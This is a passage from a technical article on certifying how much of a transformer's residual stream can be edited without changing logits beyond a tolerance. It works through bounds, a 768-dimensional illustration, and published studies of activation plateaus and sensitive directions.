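Given the largest acceptable logit change, we can solve the bound for the largest read gain a direction can have. The certified share of the residual stream is the fraction of directions whose read gain does not exceed that value.

### The counting procedure

The count takes five steps:

1. Choose a logit tolerance η, a largest change c and the set of inputs.
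2. Divide η by the most that a secondary change of length 1 can move a logit. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a secondary change of length 0.045.
3. Divide that length by the downstream multiplier from the recursion. This gives the largest output change that each sublayer may make in response to the edit itself.
4. Subtract the output change that rescaling can cause. Divide what is left by the sublayer's output change per unit of read gain, which gives the largest read gain allowed.
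5. Count the singular values of the stacked read-in matrices that are no larger than this gain.

The count is the dimension of the largest subspace in which the stack stretches no unit vector by more than the allowed gain. A few other directions might pass, since their separate gains can be smaller than their gain in the stack. If a direction fails the test, this proof can't rule out that it matters, though it may not.

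### An illustration with 768 dimensions

The following invented model uses LayerNorm and has the same numbers as the running example: 24 sublayers that all respond like the GELU MLP with checked readings, centered residual vectors of length at least 50, and a tolerance of 0.1. The edit removes a component of at most 0.1 instead of 2, because removing 2 already causes too much rescaling. No later sublayer writes along the removed directions.

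The stack has a gain of exactly zero for the all-ones direction. Its next 12 singular values double from 0.0001 to 0.2048, and the other 755 are larger. This probably overstates the number of weak directions, since a tall random stack would have none except the all-ones one.

| Multiplier | Output change allowed per sublayer | Part used by rescaling | Read gain allowed | Directions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
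| Mild: 24 (L = 0) | 0.0019 | 0.0003 | 0.0049 | 7 (0.9%) |
| Moderate: 88 (L = 0.1) | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Severe: 16.8 million (L = 1) | 0.000000003 | 0.0003 | none | 1 (0.1%) |

In the last row only the all-ones direction is left, and it passes for changes of any size.

The certified share depends on the length c of the change as much as on the model. With L = 0.1, a change in any direction can grow at most 9.8-fold over the 24 sublayers, so every change of length up to 0.0046 stays within the tolerance η, and the certified share is 100%. At a length of 0.1, it is 0.5%. A certified share therefore can't be interpreted without c and η.

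### Why a subspace needs a joint bound

Suppose a read-in matrix has a single row with 100 entries of 0.1. Each coordinate has a gain of 0.1, but the unit vector that mixes them evenly has a gain of 1. Counting singular vectors instead of coordinates avoids this problem, because the limit on gain then holds for every unit vector in their span.

Directions that pass the test separately can fail it together because their combined change is larger. In the mild case above, six directions besides the all-ones one pass separately. If the component along each can reach 0.1, their combined length can reach 0.245. Rescaling then grows sixfold, to 0.0020 per sublayer, which alone exceeds the limit of 0.0019. Only the four weakest directions can be removed together in this case, and only one can be removed in the moderate case. The counts in the table hold for whole subspaces only if 0.1 limits the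 total length removed.

Directions can also interact. For example, one direction may move only a gated neuron's gate reading and another only its up reading. If both readings start at zero, changing either one alone leaves the neuron's output at zero, but raising both by 2 makes the output 3.5.

The tolerances of separate certificates add if each certificate covers every possible residual vector, because the second still applies after the first edit, so k certificates, each with tolerance η, give a joint tolerance of kη. A certificate that covers only a region of residual vectors may no longer apply once another edit has moved the vector.

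### Share of dimensions and share of length

The seven directions in the mild case are 0.9% of the dimensions. But apart from the all-ones direction, which LayerNorm removes, the certificate covers a component of length at most 0.1 in a residual vector of length 50, which is at most 0.0004% of the squared length.

The opposite also happens. If one coordinate of a 768-dimensional vector is 1,000 and the rest are 1, a single dimension holds 99.9% of the squared length. *Which the Eye Fears* reports massive activations of this type, with 5 to 10 such coordinates per model. It also describes an experiment in which the MLP input matrices of the 1.28-billion-parameter model were frozen at random orthogonal values throughout training. The number of massive coordinates rose only from 10 to 11, but the largest activation fell from 2,270 to 681. The share of squared length in these coordinates can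 therefore change a lot while their share of the dimensions stays about the same.

Someone who wants to store fewer numbers per token needs to know the share of dimensions, while the share of length is more relevant to an analysis that leaves part of each activation unexplained.

### Late and early edits

An edit after the last layer causes no secondary changes. In the illustration, the largest read gain allowed for a removal of 0.1 therefore rises to 1.8, about 370 times the limit in the mild case. All 12 weak directions pass, as do the all-ones direction and any other direction with a gain of up to 1.8. If the change is no longer than 0.045, every direction passes.

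This advantage disappears quickly as the number of remaining sublayers grows. With L = 1 and four sublayers remaining, the allowed gain is 0.0085 and eight directions pass. With twelve remaining, the multiplier is 4,095 and rescaling alone exceeds the limit, so only the all-ones direction passes.

A direction that passes at the last layer may not be safe at an earlier one. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and split each residual vector into four perpendicular parts. The first lies along the unembedding row of the token the model currently predicts, and the next two contain the directions that vary most between prompts after the component along that row is removed. On prompts with one-word answers, these three parts together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, compared with 2,880 to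 8,192 dimensions in the models' full residual streams.

The fourth part contains the remaining thousands of directions. Each has little influence on the current token, but Guda's interventions showed that the model depends on this part at every step of generation. A weak effect on the next token is therefore a poor reason to call the whole set negligible. The interventions don't show that each direction matters, because disturbing thousands of them at once is a very large edit.

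### What published measurements allow

As of late 2026, no published work seems to report what share of a trained language model's residual stream can be certified. Two papers contain percentages that readers could mistake for that share.

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) copies the blocks of a model into a simple format and certifies how closely each copy matches the original. For larger models, a copy usually has to match the original block to within a small error on at least 94% of tokens to be certified. This is a share of tokens rather than directions, and it covers only the tested prompts, of which there were two in one GPT-2 Small run. Andric also uses the proof language Lean to prove a rule, similar to the recursion, for combining the errors of successive blocks. The simplest form of the rule requires every block to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which Andric says nobody can currently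 prove for real transformers.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, estimate that 86% to 94% of the activation space is "semantically inert". They collected activations from 200 prompts at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, computed the singular values of the covariance matrix, and counted those above 0.01. They found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. By their formula, the inert share should be about 98.5% for Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 93% to 94% for Qwen's 2,048. The published percentages match dividing the counts by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions.

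A more basic problem is that covariance measures which directions activations vary in, not which directions later layers use. If the calculation used one activation per prompt, 200 prompts could span at most 200 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would look inert even if later layers used them. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether their inert space matches the directions that leave the logits unchanged.

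Their own logit test also suggests caution. They added a random vector with the same length as a steering vector (a vector added to activations to change a model's behavior) and perpendicular to it. The logits changed by a Euclidean distance of 41 to 118 in Qwen and 62 to 121 in Llama. With vocabularies of roughly 130,000 to 150,000 tokens, this is an RMS change of at least 0.1 per logit, so at least one logit changed by 0.1 or more in every test. The text still scored about the same on traits such as politeness.

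No certified share has been published, and the architecture and measured spectra support only a few statements about it. In GPT-2 Small, the certified share is at least 1 in 768 for edits of any size at any layer, because of the all-ones direction. RMSNorm models have no such guaranteed direction. For edits after the last layer, the effective null space that Stolfo and colleagues identified contains 12 candidate directions in GPT-2 Small (1.6% of dimensions) and 40 in LLaMA 2 7B (1.0%). These directions would still need to be checked against a stated c and η.

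### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Measured tolerance is much greater than the bounds guarantee. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token texts and rotated the last token's residual vector after the first layer towards random directions, keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence of the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then rose quickly. They call the flat part an activation plateau.

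For a vector of length 56, which is typical at this layer, a 40-degree rotation is a change of length 38. The certificate in the illustration covers changes of length up to 0.1. These lengths aren't directly comparable, because the experiment measured KL divergence for sampled directions and texts, while the certificate bounds the worst-case change in every logit.

A plateau isn't completely flat either. KL divergence grows with the square of small logit changes, so a response proportional to the edit looks flat in KL while the edit is small. Daniel Lee's 2024 post on later experiments with GPT-2 Small reports that for small edits, the last layer's residual stream moves a distance proportional to the size of the edit.

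Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than moving towards a random one. They took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to the directions it uses for computation. Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in this result because of a problem with the baseline.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, explain the problem. The direction from the original activation to a target is the target minus the original, so moving along it also removes part of the original. Their improved baseline uses the difference between two other activations, randomly generated with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They tested it at the sixth layer on about 2 million tokens, with edits of length up to 101. (Two real activations there are 82 apart on average.)

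When the direction no longer included the original activation, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between random ones. Directions drawn uniformly from all of space had much less effect than either. A test of near-null directions should therefore compare them with both uniform random directions and differences between random activations, because even an ordinary uniform direction looks insensitive when compared only with those differences.

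Plateaus also depend on where the edit starts. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) compared real activations with artificial ones, some of them built from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The regions around real activations were flatter than those around artificial ones, even artificial ones designed to have similar statistics. A proof that covers every possible residual vector has to include the less stable artificial ones, so it can't rely on the plateaus.

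### Stable regions and their boundaries

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested larger models, including OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. After the first layer, they moved the last token's vector in a straight line from its activation in one passage to its activation in the other. In the OLMo and Qwen2 models, the output typically stayed near its starting point, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed near the end point. The jump was sharper in larger models and with more training, while the output of untrained models changed almost evenly along the line. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

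Sharper jumps loosen a worst-case bound. If 80% of the change happens within a tenth of the line, the slope there is eight times the average. A model can therefore become less sensitive around typical activations while its Lipschitz constant rises. A regional certificate would have to exclude inputs near a boundary, and nobody yet has a way to prove that an input is far from one without heavy computation. In Qwen2 0.5B, hundreds or thousands of MLP gates changed sign as the path crossed a single boundary, so the boundary doesn't correspond to one neuron that a proof could check.

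Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They repeated the interpolation while holding either all the attention outputs or all the MLP outputs at their averages over the path. Holding attention fixed made little difference, but holding the MLPs fixed removed the plateaus. Plateaus also appeared in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm. Each extra layer between the edit and the measurement made the plateaus flatter, so early edits had flatter plateaus than late ones.

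The certificate behaves in the opposite way, since extra layers make the bound larger. The recursion does not account for suppression. If a sublayer's output opposes the deviation it receives, the deviation can shrink while the bound grows, which is why the bound was so loose for the blocks of Furuya and colleagues. The recursion also omits suppression by neurons on a flat part of their activation function, unless the proof checks each neuron's range.

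It is unclear how much of the measured flatness comes from real suppression. Shinkle and Heimersheim divided the distance to the starting output by the sum of the distances to both end outputs. This fraction can also stay small because the two ends move farther apart from layer to layer, even if the original deviation doesn't shrink.

### The 2026 study of feature directions

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether models suppress some directions more than others. It starts from the theory that a model represents more features (properties of the text) than it has dimensions, so the features interfere slightly with each other. A model that computes with such features should suppress small mixed disturbances but still respond to a single feature.

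For the main experiment, they rotated the residual vector at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median change over 30 short texts passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the maximum response of the less responsive one.

They then rotated towards mixtures of the two directions. After adjusting for how sensitive each direction is by itself, they fitted the breaking points with the curve

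xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions in the mixture. If p is 2, the curve is a circle and mixtures break the plateau as easily as the pure directions. If p is greater than 2, mixtures have to be larger. The last column converts p into how much larger an even mixture has to be.

| Direction type | How they obtained it | Mean p | Extra size for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
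| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Most active directions in the autoencoder's list | 2.28 | 4% |
| MELBO | Search for the direction that changes a later layer most | 2.21 | 3% |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 1% |
| PCA | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 0.5% |
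| Random | Uniform over all directions | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The first three types are candidate features and the others are controls. The contrastive result also held in five other models, with different layers, thresholds and measures of change. The effect is fairly small, but imperfect candidates would make it look smaller than it is. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention other possible explanations, such as plateaus reflecting a general robustness, or later layers pushing unusual activations back towards typical ones.

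They also found that the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive, measured by KL divergence. None of the six types was chosen for a small read gain, so the study doesn't test near-null directions. But it shows a risk in testing a subspace one basis vector at a time. If the fitted curve extends to more than two directions, then at p = 2.42 a singular vector that mixes 100 features evenly would tolerate a change about 1.5 times as large as a single feature would. The most sensitive directions in the subspace might then lie between the basis vectors tested.

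### Searching for the most damaging change

A search over the whole subspace addresses this. It looks for an allowed edit that moves some logit as far as possible:

1. Pick a text from the certificate's input set and a random starting edit in the subspace, with length at most c. Starting from no edit doesn't work if the search maximizes the squared change, because its gradient is zero there.
2. Run the model with and without the edit, and compute the gradient of the logit change with respect to the edit.
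3. Move the edit along the gradient, keeping only the part inside the subspace. If its length exceeds c, shorten it to c.
4. Repeat until the change stops growing, then try other starting points, logits and texts.

MELBO does something similar over the whole residual stream, so restricting it to the subspace is a reasonable place to start. For a removal certificate, the edit must also be one that removal could produce on that text.

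Any edit the search finds does change the output by the measured amount, so the true worst-case change is at least that large. If the certified limit is 0.1 and the search finds a change of 0.002, the true worst case lies between them, and the limit is at most 50 times the true worst case. If the search found a change of 0.12, the proof or the code would have an error.

We can't tell from the gap alone whether the bound is loose or the search is weak. Random probing is a poor search. If the response is linear and one direction in a 100-dimensional subspace causes nearly all of it, a random edit typically reaches only about a tenth of the maximum. Following the gradient usually does much better, but it can stop at a local maximum, and on a plateau the gradient may barely indicate where the boundary is. Starting some searches with edits of the full length c helps with this.

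Brau and colleagues describe the same problem in image classifiers, where many defenses resisted every known attack and then failed when someone improved the search. They also point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, so a model can be very hard to disturb even if there is no way to prove it. An example would be a near-null subspace where long searches find almost no effect on the output but the best bound is vacuous.
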